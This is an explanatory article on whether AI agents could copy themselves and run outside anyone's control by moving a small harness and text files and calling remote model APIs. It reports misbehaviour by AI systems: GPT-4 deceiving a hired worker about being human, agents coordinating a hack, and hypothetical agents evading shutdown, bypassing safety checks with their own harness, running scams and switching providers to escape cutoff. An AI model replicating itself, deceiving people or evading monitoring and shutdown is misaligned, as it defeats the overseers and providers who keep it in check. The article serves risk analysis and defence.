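# Could AI models with network access run themselves as agents through remote model APIs?

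## What an AI agent is made of and where its model runs

An AI agent combines an AI model with an ordinary program so that the model can work towards a goal over many steps. The model produces text. The program treats some of that text as commands, runs them, and sends the results back to the model with a request for the next step. People use agents to write software, handle email and search the web, and run them on laptops, rented machines and the systems of the companies that make the models.

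An agent's program is small, and it needs only an internet connection to reach a model that runs somewhere else. Some researchers therefore argue that a capable model with a computer and a connection could set up such an agent and keep it running with no person in charge. Others answer that such an agent would stay weak because the company that runs its model can cut it off, or that the agents that seem to run themselves have people behind them. Much of the disagreement is about where the parts of an agent are located and who controls each of them.

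### The parts

Here, a model is a trained AI system that takes in text and produces text, including instructions for software tools. Training determines the model's weights, a very large set of numbers. Anyone with the weight files and suitable hardware can run the model. Running a model to get output is called inference.

Florida Atlantic University's *Harnesses & the Agent Loop* describes a model as a function that takes in text and returns text, and that cannot open a file, run a command or check whether its answer was right. A separate program, called the harness or sometimes the scaffold, has to do those things. It calls the model repeatedly, keeps the model's notes and carries out the model's actions. The Florida page sums this up as agent = model + harness. An agent's results vary with the quality of its harness, but all harnesses divide the work this way. The computer that runs the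 harness is called the host. It may be someone's laptop, but it is often a rented machine in a data centre.

The host does not need a copy of the weights. Model providers are companies that run models on their own computers and sell access through a model API (application programming interface), an online service that receives text from a program and returns the model's output. Each request includes a credential that identifies the customer's account. Some developers also publish their models' weights for anyone to download and run, and these are called open-weight models. Running a large one takes expensive hardware, so many users of these models also call them through an API.

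### One turn of the loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) gives a first-hand account of how the parts of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, work together. The harness runs on the user's own machine. Suppose a user asks Codex to add a diagram to a project's README, the file that introduces the project. The harness first assembles a prompt, the text the model will receive, from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a note of which folders the agent may change, and the user's request. It then sends the prompt to the model API. The provider's software converts the text into tokens, whole numbers that stand for pieces of text. The model generates more tokens, and the software converts those back into text.

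The response is either a message for the user or a request for a tool call. Here the model might first request a command that prints the README. The harness runs the command on the user's machine, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The next response may request an edit to the file, and the one after that may request a check that the edit worked. The cycle ends and control returns to the user when a response contains a message for the user and no further request.

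An agent's behaviour is hard to describe without verbs such as "choose" and "decide". In *Agents of Chaos*, a study of agents in live use, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) use such words only for observable behaviour and make no claim about inner experience. The arguments about self-running agents require only this behavioural sense of the words.

Codex sends the whole history with every request, so the provider's server doesn't need to store anything between requests. As a result, the total amount of text it sends grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. A long task can also exhaust the model's context window, the largest amount of text the model can handle in one call. Before that happens, the harness replaces the history with a shorter version.

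In this design, the harness keeps the running record of an agent's work on the host, and the provider supplies one response at a time. Codex is a partial exception because its record includes encrypted passages of the model's reasoning, which OpenAI's servers can decrypt but the user's machine cannot. A harness that switched to another company's model partway through a task could no longer use those passages.

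### Three jobs, usually on different machines

*A basic systems architecture for AI agents that do autonomous research*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes the common phrase "the machine that the AI agent is running on" as ambiguous, because an agent involves three jobs that different computers normally do. An inference server holds the model's weights and answers API requests. A scaffold server keeps the agent's state and runs a loop in which it queries the inference server, interprets each response and passes on the actions. An execution server runs the code the model writes and returns the results.

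The essay gives the example of a Claude agent on a personal laptop (Claude is the AI company Anthropic's model). The agent's commands run on the laptop, while inference happens in Anthropic's data centre, which the laptop can reach only through the API. The agent could delete the laptop's files or send messages from it, but it would be no better placed than an outside hacker to steal Claude's weights.

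The three jobs do not need separate machines. That laptop runs both the harness and the commands, and small set-ups often work this way. Larger ones tend to separate the jobs because inference hardware is expensive and works more efficiently when it handles requests from many users in batches, and because one central harness service can direct many execution machines.

Anthropic made this change in Managed Agents, its service for running agents on customers' behalf. *Scaling Managed Agents*, an engineering post the company published in April 2026, explains that the first design put the harness, the session log and the sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to limit what an agent can reach, in a single container. When a container failed, the session was lost. Anthropic's engineers then moved the harness and the log out of the container. Now, if a sandbox fails, the harness passes the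 error to the model and can start a new sandbox. If the harness fails, a new one reads the log and resumes from the last event. The harness has no information about whether its commands run in a container, on a phone or in a Pokémon emulator. The separation also cut the median wait for a first response by roughly 60%, because sessions no longer had to wait for a container they might never use.

Where the jobs run also determines who can watch or stop an agent. Whoever controls the inference server can monitor the requests that reach it. Redwood Research expects even basic monitoring there to catch blatant cases of unauthorised agents inside an AI company. Whoever controls the harness can have it check each action before execution, for instance by asking a weaker but more trusted model to review it. In Managed Agents, Anthropic controls both the inference server and the harness. When a customer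 runs a harness on their own host, the provider can monitor only what reaches the inference server.

### OpenClaw

OpenClaw, a free and open-source framework that drew wide attention in early 2026, gives users control of the harness. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version in November 2025, when the software had a different name. The software connects a model of the user's choice to messaging apps, files, a command line and a scheduler. The *Agent loop* section of its documentation lists the stages of a run as "intake, context assembly, model inference, tool execution, streaming, persistence". This is the same cycle as in Codex, and the last two stages deliver the reply and store the record.

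OpenClaw agents differ from one another mostly in the contents of a folder of plain text files. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* describes each file. SOUL.md describes the agent's persona, tone and limits, and IDENTITY.md gives its name. AGENTS.md holds operating instructions, including how to use memory. MEMORY.md keeps lasting facts and decisions, and a separate file for each day holds running notes. The harness puts the main files into the prompt when a session starts, so the model's first reply reflects the agent's name, manner and history, although the model has retained nothing from earlier sessions. By default, the harness inserts at most 60,000 characters of these files, or about ten thousand words. The agent can rewrite any of the files, including its own operating instructions.

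The model, by contrast, is a setting, which OpenClaw's documentation gives in the form provider/model. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) lists models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek among those that the harness can call. A user who changes the setting keeps the same files, and in that sense the same agent, but with a different model. The commands can also run on a different computer from the loop, as OpenClaw's guide to remote machines explains. With a remote provider, the computer with the loop calls the model and the weights are elsewhere, although the guide loosely lists "runs the model" among that computer's jobs.

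The agents that Shapira and colleagues studied sent email, installed software and edited files on machines that contained no model. Each agent ran day and night on its own isolated virtual machine, a rented share of a larger computer that behaves like a separate one, with 20 gigabytes of storage. Two agents used Claude Opus 4.6, and four used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model. The harness reached both models through APIs. Kimi's weights can be downloaded, but they would not have fit in 20 gigabytes.

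### How much there is to copy

In API-only replication, an agent copies its harness and files to another host and keeps using a remote model from there. Researchers on one side of the dispute worry about this possibility. Weight replication means also copying the model's weights, which are far larger than the harness and files, and running them on other computers.

Allow 1 megabyte for the agent's own files. That is generous, since a megabyte holds about a million characters of plain English, some sixteen times what OpenClaw puts into a prompt by default. Now take a model with 500 billion weights and store each in two bytes:

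500,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 1,000,000,000,000 bytes = 1 terabyte

The model is a million times larger than the agent's files. On a slow home connection uploading 10 megabits a second, the agent's 1 megabyte (8 megabits) takes 0.8 seconds to upload. The model's 1 terabyte (8 million megabits) takes 800,000 seconds, or a little over nine days. A model with 500 billion weights is not large by current standards. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reported that the French company Mistral had released a model twice that size. At two bytes per weight, its files would take more than eighteen days to upload on the same connection.

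The argument should not rely too heavily on the nine-day figure. A data-centre link of 10 gigabits a second would move the terabyte in under a quarter of an hour, and developers can shrink the file by storing each weight in fewer than two bytes, with some loss of accuracy. Two other differences between the weights and the agent's files are more reliable. Companies that want to protect their weights can cap the upload speed of the machines that hold them, but a cap does little to stop a 1-megabyte file. The weights are also useless without specialised chips to run them, whereas the agent's files need only a cheap host that can run an ordinary program.

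The 1 megabyte excludes the harness and the credentials for the model API. In OpenClaw's case, the harness is public software that any host can download. OpenClaw stores the credentials and the full session records outside the folder of text files, and its documentation warns users against putting keys in the folder. A copy of the folder alone would therefore have the agent's identity and memory but no means of calling a model. A credential is only a short string of characters, so size is no obstacle to copying one, but somebody has to issue it and the provider can cancel it.

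### Three meanings of "acting autonomously"

In the mildest sense, an agent acts autonomously when it finishes a task unsupervised. Bolin notes that Codex may make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn before returning control to the user. The user still sets the task and receives the result. Such agents are in everyday commercial use, and neither side of the dispute doubts that they work.

In a stronger sense, an agent runs itself if it keeps working when nobody is attending to it. OpenClaw has a "heartbeat" for this, which by default prompts the model every 30 minutes to go through a checklist file and act on anything that needs attention. Users can also schedule jobs for set times. Bau Lab is a Northeastern University laboratory whose members took part in the study by Shapira and colleagues. Its page *OpenClaw AI Agents* describes agents that keep running whether or not anyone is talking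 to them and that repaired their own email connection at three in the morning without being asked.

An agent could in principle write its own next steps into the checklist file and work through them from one heartbeat to the next, but the agents in the study did this very rarely or not at all. They tended to ask their owners for detailed instructions, even when an owner had told them to act autonomously, and people initiated most of what they did. Setting up email took a lot of human help, although one agent worked through the problem by itself over several hours. Shapira and colleagues place their agents at level 2 on a 0-to-5 scale of autonomy devised by Reuth Mirsky, one of the co-authors. An agent at that level can carry out well-defined sub-tasks but cannot reliably recognise when a task is beyond it.

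Faulty software explains some of this, since heartbeats and scheduled jobs often failed to run. But even after the researchers repaired the set-up, they saw no such self-direction without explicit instructions. The study lasted two weeks and used models from early 2026, so it is better evidence of what those agents did by default than of what a later model could do if asked.

In the strongest sense, an agent that runs itself keeps going against the wishes of whoever is responsible for it, and more than one party may be responsible. Shapira and colleagues distinguish the owner, who configures an agent and can change or withdraw its permissions, from the provider, which supplies the model. An agent could run with its owner's approval but break the provider's rules, or it could keep running after its owner tries to shut it down. Redwood Research describes a version inside an AI company, in which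 a model working on an execution server writes a second harness there that lacks the company's safety checks, and uses it to call the company's own inference server. The company loses control of the agent's loop even though the weights stay where they are.

The dispute over self-running agents is mainly about these two stronger senses, and an agent can fit one without fitting the other. If someone starts an agent, pays for its model in advance and then forgets about it, the agent is running unattended, but nobody has yet tried to stop it. Whether it would keep running if someone tried depends on the host, the payment account and the model API, and some person or company controls each of those.

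## The view that a program and a model API are enough

Hosts, payment services and model APIs all belong to somebody else, but each of them is also for sale. People who think that an agent could run itself without a copy of any model start from there. Put as strongly as they put it, the argument has four premises:

1. A harness is a small program that anyone can download.
2. Current models can write software, install it and keep it working.
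3. Companies rent out computers and sell inference to customers who pay.
4. An agent can earn the money for both online.

If all four conditions hold, an agent can set up a second agent like itself on a new host and pay for both to call a remote model. Neither agent needs a copy of the weights, so a company could not prevent this even by guarding its weights perfectly.

*Personality Self-Replicators*, a post by eggsyntax on the forum LessWrong dated 5 March 2026, gives the fullest version of this view. The "personality" is an OpenClaw agent's own text files, which total about 50 kilobytes. In the post's harmless example, an owner tells her agent one night to copy itself to a rented server. By morning she has two agents with the same character and instructions, and she still controls both. In the cases that worry eggsyntax, nobody is in control, because the owner has stopped paying attention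 or the copy runs somewhere the owner cannot reach.

### How firm the premises are

The first premise is an engineering fact, although "small" needs qualification. Willison (2026), in *Andrej Karpathy talks about "Claws"*, quotes the AI researcher Karpathy on a rival to OpenClaw whose core is about 4,000 lines of code. OpenClaw is much bigger. eggsyntax counted 8,000 files and 4.7 million words in it, and doubted that any human knew all of it. But its code was public, with about 51,000 forks (other people's copies of the code) at the time, so its size does not hinder an agent that copies itself.

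The second premise is established for writing software but is closer to a forecast for operating it unsupervised. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected*, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase by June 2026. Bau Lab describes OpenClaw agents that install the tools they need and fix the bugs they meet. In both cases, though, people were nearby to notice when something went wrong. eggsyntax considered the technical side of setting up a copy trivial for the models of early 2026. One commenter objected that almost every agent they had used failed websites' bot checks, and so would struggle to open the accounts it needed.

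Nobody disputes that hosts and inference are for sale, but the argument requires the agent to buy them itself. In the study by Shapira and colleagues, the researchers were the customers. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, accept that buying is difficult for an agent because it has no legal identity to show a bank, and they propose cryptocurrency as the solution. Whoever holds a cryptocurrency wallet's secret key controls the wallet, which need not be tied to a verified person. An agent could therefore hold money, but it remains unclear which sellers will take it and on what terms.

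The fourth premise is a forecast. eggsyntax wrote that many early attempts to have agents fund themselves failed but some succeeded, and expected more successes because an agent can afford to work for far less than a human. Qu and colleagues cite agents that completed freelance projects, and one that reportedly earned about $200 in a week from 2,000 blog posts. They concede that most benchmarks test agents on one isolated task at a time, which is a poor guide to whether an agent could keep paying its bills.

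All of the premises also have to be true of the same agent for as long as it runs. An agent that succeeds at each task nine times in ten will often fail to complete several in a row.

### Earlier versions of the idea

Researchers tested something very like API-only replication in 2023. OpenAI gave early versions of GPT-4 to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, before releasing the model. According to a footnote in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), ARC connected GPT-4 to a simple loop that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC then investigated whether this program, running on a cloud machine with a little money and a model API account, could make more money, set up copies of itself and become harder to stop.

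ARC found the versions of GPT-4 it tested ineffective at the task, though it had no chance to fine-tune the model (train it further for the purpose) or to test the version that OpenAI released. The model also had a lot of human help. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that a human helper acted as its web browser. In the best-known episode, GPT-4 told a hired worker that it was a person with poor eyesight so that the worker would solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out. A researcher passed the messages between them. Even with this help, the model's longer plans tended to fail.

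Later that year the same group's evaluators published *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), which defined "autonomous replication and adaptation". Under this definition the agent installs "its own weights and scaffolding" on new systems. The evaluators included the weights because they wanted a threshold that would still bound the risk if somebody leaked or stole a model, since an agent might then have access to the weights. The definition suited that purpose, but it tied the idea of replication to weights.

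*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) reviews a task in which Anthropic asked a model to write a simple worm (a program that spreads from computer to computer) directed by a language model. According to the paper, the resulting script mainly called cloud models such as Claude or Gemini rather than using a model on the local machine.

In April 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute published *RepliBench*, a set of tests that divides autonomous replication into obtaining the model's weights, getting copies running on new computers, obtaining money or computing power, and keeping access to that computing power. According to eggsyntax, the benchmark focuses mainly on weight replication but also includes a case labelled "API only".

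If an agent can use a remote model, it does not need to steal weights, so failing every test of weight theft would not show that it cannot replicate. This matters because UK AISI reasons that a model which cannot do all the component tasks probably cannot replicate, and offers this as support for arguing that a model is safe because it is incapable. For an agent using a remote model, that support would have to come from failures in the other three areas. UK AISI also does not treat success on every component as proof that a model could carry out the full replication process.

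The API-only case got little space in the published work. A former member of UK AISI's staff, commenting under *Personality Self-Replicators*, recalled that colleagues had analysed the case internally but couldn't be persuaded to include much discussion of it. eggsyntax had not known about the case when writing the post, and added a note on 25 March 2026 saying that any credit for the idea should go to RepliBench. eggsyntax had earlier credited *The Inevitable Evolution of AI Agents*, an essay from before OpenClaw about hypothetical agents that pay for their own API use.

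ARC's experiment has a better claim than any of them to being the first attempt. RepliBench and eggsyntax instead treated the API-only case as a separate threat with its own requirements.

### What an agent without a sponsor would need

Qu and colleagues, at the National University of Singapore and the University of California, Berkeley, define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that obtains and spends the resources it runs on and needs no continuing human participation. It would rely on earning an income, spreading over several hosts, and modifying itself.

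For income, their condition is that expected revenue over some period, E[R], at least covers the cost of operating:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

The terms on the right are the costs of inference, outside tools, the host, payment fees, and failed attempts that the agent must repeat. The model enters the formula only as a cost. The condition has the same form whether the agent pays a provider for API calls or rents chips and runs an open-weight model, so the paper can discuss self-sovereignty without addressing where the weights are.

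An agent that breaks even can still stop in a moment if someone closes its one host or account. Spreading over several hosts is meant to solve this, and here the condition compares two rates:

λ_spawn > λ_takedown

For the number of copies to grow, new ones have to start faster than people shut the old ones down. If each copy starts another every five days on average and lasts ten days on average, the number grows by about 10% a day and doubles roughly every seven days. If each copy instead starts another every ten days and lasts five, the number halves roughly every seven days.

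The inequality does not guarantee survival. With the rates above, a line that starts from a single copy still dies out half the time, because the first copy may be shut down before it has made a second. (In the standard model of births and deaths, the chance of extinction from one individual is the death rate divided by the birth rate, here 0.1/0.2.) Starting with ten copies would lower the risk to about one in a thousand, but that calculation assumes that shutdowns happen independently. If all the copies call the same provider and the provider learns to recognise them, it can cancel all their accounts at once, so the average shutdown rate up to that point is a poor guide to the risk.

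The proposal includes self-modification because websites change their rules and profitable work runs out. An agent would monitor its own results, propose a change to its tools or strategy, test it, adopt it, and undo it if results got worse. Agents such as OpenClaw's can already rewrite their own instructions, but a rewrite can also break something that worked. The paper lists this risk among the unsolved problems, along with sites that ban automated accounts and hostile text that tricks an agent into giving its money away.

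The paper divides this into four levels. An agent at the first level can use tools but runs on a sponsor's accounts. At the second it pays its own costs, at the third it can survive the loss of a host, and at the fourth it also adapts. Qu and colleagues argue that the mechanisms for the fourth level already exist separately, and they call such agents "a near-term possibility". They did not build one or run an experiment. Their case that the parts exist is fairly good, but the paper has no direct evidence that the parts would work together for months without anyone repairing them.

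### Selection among the copies

The evolutionary argument starts from agents that have already begun to copy themselves. Natural selection requires that copies resemble their parents, that they differ from one another, and that those differences affect how many copies survive. API-only agents would meet all three conditions. Their text files pass from parent to copy, the agents edit them, and some edits would help a copy stay funded or avoid being shut down. eggsyntax counts even one new line in a memory file as a mutation.

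*The Inevitable Evolution of AI Agents* illustrates this with a story. A programmer gives "Agent A" $50, tells it to find freelance coding jobs, and leaves it to work alone. Its first job pays $40 and costs $30 in model calls. Once its balance passes $150, it copies itself, as instructed, and gives the copy a debugging tip it has learned, which is to keep a log of every fix already tried. A later descendant bids low for work and prospers, while another takes jobs that are too hard for it and runs out of money. A third collects payment in advance, delivers nothing, and copies itself dozens of times before the platforms notice. The paper states that agents of the time could not yet support themselves.

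A small difference in how well agents spread can have a large effect. Suppose two agents start with 100 copies each, and in every round each copy of the first leaves one surviving copy on average, while each copy of the second leaves 1.1. After 52 rounds there are still about 100 copies of the first, but about 14,200 of the second (100 × 1.1^52). The difference could come from something like a better debugging tip in the second agent's files, and neither agent's files have to mention spreading.

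Selection favours agents that spread, whatever they intend. eggsyntax compares the agents to chain letters, which get passed on whether or not what they say is true. On this view, it doesn't matter if an agent's talk about its own survival imitates science fiction, so long as the talk leads to more copies. An ordinary computer virus stops at an obstacle its author did not foresee, but each agent can try something else and write down what worked for the next copy.

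One commenter on *Personality Self-Replicators* expected early self-replicators to produce many cheap offspring. A parent could give one copy enough cryptocurrency for about 500 million tokens of model use, or give a hundred copies enough for 5 million each. The commenter thought the hundred copies were the better choice because agents are bad at holding on to money, and if a swindler empties one wallet, the other 99 copies carry on. The commenter also warned against measures that reduce the number of such agents without eliminating them, comparing the remaining agents to bacteria that survive a course of antibiotics.

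*Evolving AI* (2026), a blog post about a paper in the journal PNAS, draws the same comparison and adds that an AI system can design a useful mutation instead of waiting for one to occur by chance. The paper distinguishes breeding, in which people choose which systems reproduce, from open selection, in which nobody chooses. It warns that open selection reliably produces cheating and parasitism "even in very simple systems".

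That claim is about evolving systems in general. API-only agents would differ from most of them because their copies inherit text, and editing a memory file doesn't retrain the model. eggsyntax accepts that selection could work only within the limits of the underlying model. If a provider has trained a model to refuse certain requests, every copy that calls it is subject to the same training. Selection could still favour wording that draws fewer refusals, or copies that switch to another model, so the limit isn't fixed.

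*Persona self-replication experiment*, posted in April 2026, gives some evidence on whether a character survives a change of model. The experimenters took an "awakened" persona from online communities and fine-tuned GPT-4o to support it. They then had the persona direct its own transfer to an ordinary GPT-4o, and later to Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from a different company. The transfer worked well enough that the original had difficulty telling the copy from itself. But the persona spread through fine-tuning, which changes a model's weights. The experiment did not test whether a persona can transfer through text files alone, which is what an API-only agent would rely on.

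The evolutionary argument also doesn't explain the first step. Selection requires a population of agents that already earn enough to cover their costs and copy themselves faster than they disappear. A comment on *Personality Self-Replicators* suggested that such a population might be an uncontrolled route to much more capable AI. eggsyntax was less sure, and replied that many evolutionary lineages go extinct and that hardly anyone had analysed the matter.

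### Where motive comes in

The four premises describe what an agent could do but don't explain why it would start. Selection could explain why a tendency to spread becomes common, but the first agent to copy itself has to do so for some other reason.

In the written accounts, that reason usually comes from a person. Agent A copies itself because its creator told it to. Qu and colleagues assume that models follow instructions and that a developer sets the agent's overall goal, such as long-term survival or steady revenue. The agent may change its methods but not the goal. They expect developers to release such agents for profit or as open-ended experiments, and they describe three ways to handle the money: each copy keeps its own earnings, all copies share one wallet with the developer, or each copy pays the developer a kind of tax. They think the two arrangements that pay the developer are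 more likely to appear early. An early agent with a shared wallet would not be very sovereign, since the developer could stop it by withdrawing the funds.

*Personality Self-Replicators* allows for several ways such an agent could start. Someone might ask for a self-spreading agent, write a careless prompt that has the same effect, or write an ordinary prompt that leads to unlikely behaviour. When a commenter asked which of these the post meant, eggsyntax replied that the distinction mostly didn't matter. That seems right for the question of how to stop such an agent once it is running, but it is less convincing for the question of how soon one will appear. A commenter who ran an OpenClaw agent for research found that it would hardly act without asking permission, and Shapira and colleagues found much the same with theirs.

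UK AISI, by contrast, suggests that ability may be a bigger barrier than motivation, citing experiments in which models tried to disable oversight or copy themselves out of human control. Those experiments show that a model can arrive at such a plan "under the right conditions", but not how often those conditions arise in ordinary use.

### Whether it has happened

The commenter who expected many cheap offspring gave a 50% chance that such agents would appear by the end of 2026, and thought they would mostly run scams and do it rather badly. Around the same time, eggsyntax made a narrower estimate, giving a probability below 20% that self-spreading agents would cause serious harm during the year, not counting scams that people had started.

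As of early December 2026, no published account appears to show an agent outside anyone's control that pays for a remote model and copies itself from host to host. The nearest precedents are projects that people launched on purpose. Qu and colleagues mention Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a social-media account and a cryptocurrency wallet, and Spore.fun, where agents with wallets reproduce and compete in a shared environment. They consider these partial cases because most such projects depend on a single source of income, usually the sale of novelty cryptocurrencies.

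None of the alarming events of 2026 involved an agent earning enough to pay for its own rented host. ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026) reported researchers' concern about runaway bots that had got onto the internet over the summer. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated a serious case of misbehaviour from July, in which OpenAI's agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of the AI company Hugging Face. In October, Zhou and Freeman (2026) judged in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small replicators carrying their own weights might be months away, but that forecast is about weight replication rather than agents that call a remote model.

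The lack of a known case is only moderate evidence that none has occurred. As eggsyntax pointed out, a single agent that harmed nobody would look like any other small web application that calls a model. The numerous, clumsy scammers that the commenter predicted would be easier to notice, because their victims would complain and providers would see many similar accounts.

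## The view that reliance on a provider keeps such agents weak

An agent without its own copy of a model has to query a company's model for every decision it makes. Some people expect such agents to remain a limited threat because the company can stop selling them inference. They can hold this view while accepting that harnesses are small, that models can install software and that inference is for sale.

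*The Moltbot Phenomenon*, an article that calls OpenClaw by an earlier name, puts it this way: "The intelligence is rented, not local." It concludes that every agent on the internet depends on a handful of providers. "Every" is too strong, since some people run small models at home, but the claim was nearly true of the agents that worked well in early 2026.

### What a provider can do to an agent

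The provider receives every prompt it answers, and OpenClaw's prompts include the agent's main files. An agent that had written down a plan to copy itself would therefore be sending the plan to the company best placed to stop it, although somebody at the company, or some monitoring software, would still have to notice. A commenter on *Personality Self-Replicators* thought that defenders would have to judge such agents by their outward behaviour because they couldn't see the agents' files, but this is too pessimistic for the model provider.

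The model can also refuse. Another commenter, who ran an OpenClaw agent for research, expected that an agent deliberately set up to sustain itself by harmful means would fail on the leading models of the time, because they were intelligent enough but not inclined to do it. This is an informed guess, since the commenter doesn't describe trying it.

If nothing else works, the provider can cancel the account. The agent's files and harness remain on the host and its money stays in its wallet, but no program on the host can choose its next action. Qu and colleagues recognise that whoever closes an agent's host or account can stop it "irrespective of its balance", even if the agent pays its own expenses.

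A busy agent gives its provider a great many chances to notice it. OpenClaw's default heartbeat alone produces 48 calls a day. Suppose monitoring software has one chance in 10,000 of flagging any single call from an agent that nobody controls. The chance of at least one flag in 30 days is then:

48 calls a day: 1 − 0.9999^1,440 ≈ 13%

1,000 calls a day: 1 − 0.9999^30,000 ≈ 95%

So an agent that does enough to earn money and spread is much more likely to be detected than one that is mostly idle. But the calculation overstates the provider's chance of detecting an agent, because it treats each call as an independent chance. Software that misses an agent's pattern of calls once will probably miss it again.

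Providers could also cut off a whole class of agents without working out which ones have owners. In *The rise of Moltbook suggests viral AI prompts may be the next big security threat*, an article about a social network for AI agents, Edwards (2026) noted that the companies behind OpenClaw's models could cancel API keys. Part of the OpenClaw network would collapse, but the companies would risk driving away some of their most enthusiastic paying customers. A general ban is therefore more plausible as an emergency response than as routine policy.

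### Why researchers concentrated on weights

If a provider can shut down an agent, agents without a provider are more worrying. An agent with a model's weights and the hardware to run them needs no API account. It could also retrain the model, for instance to remove its refusals. A commenter on *Personality Self-Replicators* pointed out that an agent calling a leading commercial model can freely rewrite its own prompt but probably can't do any useful fine-tuning.

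The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, reflects this emphasis. Its examples of how an AI system might keep operating despite attempts to shut it down include copying its code and weights to new hardware. It cites a laboratory study in which a model was told that certain code and weights were its own and copied them to new servers. The report judged such demonstrations to be far from robust persistence, and found that agents at the time still consistently failed at longer tasks.

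METR, whose founding staff had tested GPT-4 while still part of ARC, set out the most detailed version of the weight-based threat in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (Clymer, Wijk and Barnes, November 2024). In its scenario, a developer publishes a capable model's weights or somebody steals them, and agents begin to run on them with no one in control. The agents earn money, perhaps through fraud, and use it to buy chips and run more copies. They then avoid shutdown by spreading the chips over many hidden sites, and a large population of them does serious damage.

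METR found no decisive barrier along this path, and thought the authorities would struggle to shut down agents that hid competently. It still gave the threat lower priority than others, because the path required many assumptions to hold and it was unclear whether such agents would become an important source of harm even if they could replicate.

An API-only agent could skip the early stages, since it needs neither the weights nor the chips. But METR was pessimistic about shutdown because it expected agents to run on hardware that the authorities could not find. An agent that rents its model relies on hardware in a known company's data centre, and the company can stop serving it without finding the agent's host.

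### The argument about computing power

In a LessWrong discussion six months before METR's post, Segerie (2024) argued in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* that agents with their own weights could get enough computing power to matter, and that agents able to replicate and adapt outside human control would be a point of no return. Segerie reasoned that if a chip costs about $1 an hour to rent and an agent can reliably earn that much, the number of agents can grow exponentially until something else limits it. If the model is free to download, nobody can recall it, and one surviving copy could start the spread again.

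A commenter on Segerie's post took the opposite view. Agents on the run would have to work at the fringes of society while people tried to find them and shut them down. To stay relevant, they would also have to improve as fast as the leading AI companies' models, with far less computing power. If they became rich enough to spend large sums, they would have to deceive law enforcement too. The commenter thought a superintelligence could manage all this but a model of roughly human ability could not. The commenter thought the greater worry was the millions of other models that people would deliberately trust with sensitive work.

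The commenter added that researchers had introduced autonomous replication mainly as a benchmark, because it is easy to measure and tends to accompany more dangerous abilities, and that people had since mistaken it for a threat in its own right. Another participant partly agreed but defended the benchmark as a reasonable way to put a limit on danger, because a model that can't replicate on its own probably can't do much worse things directly.

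Others doubted the premise about computing power, arguing that agents good at hacking could steal it. Such agents could also steal the leading companies' latest work instead of having to improve themselves. If the companies slowed down for safety, agents outside anyone's control might overtake them. One participant saw only about a 60% chance that humanity would respond by hunting down all autonomous AIs. Segerie replied that an agent told only to copy itself as much as possible would not have to compete with anyone, as long as it could pay for itself.

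An agent could struggle even to pay for itself if companies ran similar agents under supervision. One commenter expected this to happen first, and argued that competition among those companies would push the price of an agent's work down towards the cost of running it. If an hour of work costs $1 and earns $1, the agent has nothing left over to pay for a copy of itself. The argument applies better to honest work than to fraud, because law-abiding companies don't compete in fraud.

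Most of this discussion was about agents that run their own models. An agent that calls a remote model doesn't need to match an AI company's computing power, because it buys a little of that power with each request. When the provider releases a better model, the agent can switch to it by changing a setting, without having to improve itself. But the provider can cut it off, and other customers, including the people trying to stop it, can buy everything it gets from the provider. An agent with its own weights can't be cut off this way, but its model falls further behind every month until it trains a better one or somebody publishes one.

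### Sooner, but less harmful

In *Personality Self-Replicators*, eggsyntax expects API-only agents, because copying themselves takes less skill, to appear before models that copy their own weights. A commercial model that copied its weights would have to get them past a company's safeguards and then find somewhere to run them. eggsyntax also expects API-only agents to do less harm. A model capable of stealing and running its own weights would be advanced enough for an AI takeover to be a real risk, while an agent that can copy a text file might be no worse than a competent nuisance.

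The closer comparison, according to eggsyntax, is with computer viruses, which cause real losses of money, time and trust but don't threaten civilisation. The harms eggsyntax foresees are cryptocurrency scams, phishing, spam, and the use of computing power and bandwidth. People already do all of these things, but agents could do them more cheaply and on a larger scale.

The post's example of a costly virus is Emotet. Law enforcement agencies from eight countries seized its servers and made arrests in 2021, but within a year it was spreading again. Emotet had human operators who could rebuild it, though, while an agent without operators would have to rebuild itself.

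Much of the difference in harm comes from how capable the models are, and little of it from where the weights are. The post compares an early API-only agent, running on a model from 2026, with a later and more capable model that has escaped from its developer. An API-only agent that called the later model would also be more dangerous than today's agents, for as long as the provider kept serving it. An agent that uses an open-weight model doesn't need to steal weights, so replicating itself would not be evidence of extraordinary ability. eggsyntax allows for this and expects the two threats to merge as models improve.

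Some readers of the post thought that weak early replicators might do some good. One suggested that they would use up easy money before a more capable successor could take it. Another wanted the first defences to be poor, so that the public would be alarmed while the damage was still small. A third objected that a warning loses its value if people could have defended themselves and chose not to. The post describes such agents as a possible rehearsal for larger threats. In the comments, eggsyntax agreed that they might bring a few benefits, such as early warnings, but thought the case for direct harm was clearer.

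### Changing provider

The main reply to the dependence argument is that an agent need not stay with one provider. A commenter on *Personality Self-Replicators* argued that nobody can shut down an agent by cutting off inference if it can switch providers or fall back on an open-weight model. The same commenter had expected that agents might get out of hand within weeks or months, but admitted this was wrong because agents had not yet been autonomous enough.

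eggsyntax agreed that a sufficiently varied population of agents would be much harder to stop. It was in this exchange that eggsyntax put the chance of serious harm in 2026 below 20%. A major reason was that open-weight models were still bad at long tasks, so the agents would have to keep using a small number of companies, each of which could intervene.

Switching an OpenClaw agent to another model only requires changing a setting, but the new provider also has to accept the agent as a customer, and the new model has to be able to take over the work. The agent has to arrange this before it loses its only account, because afterward it would have no model to plan the move with.

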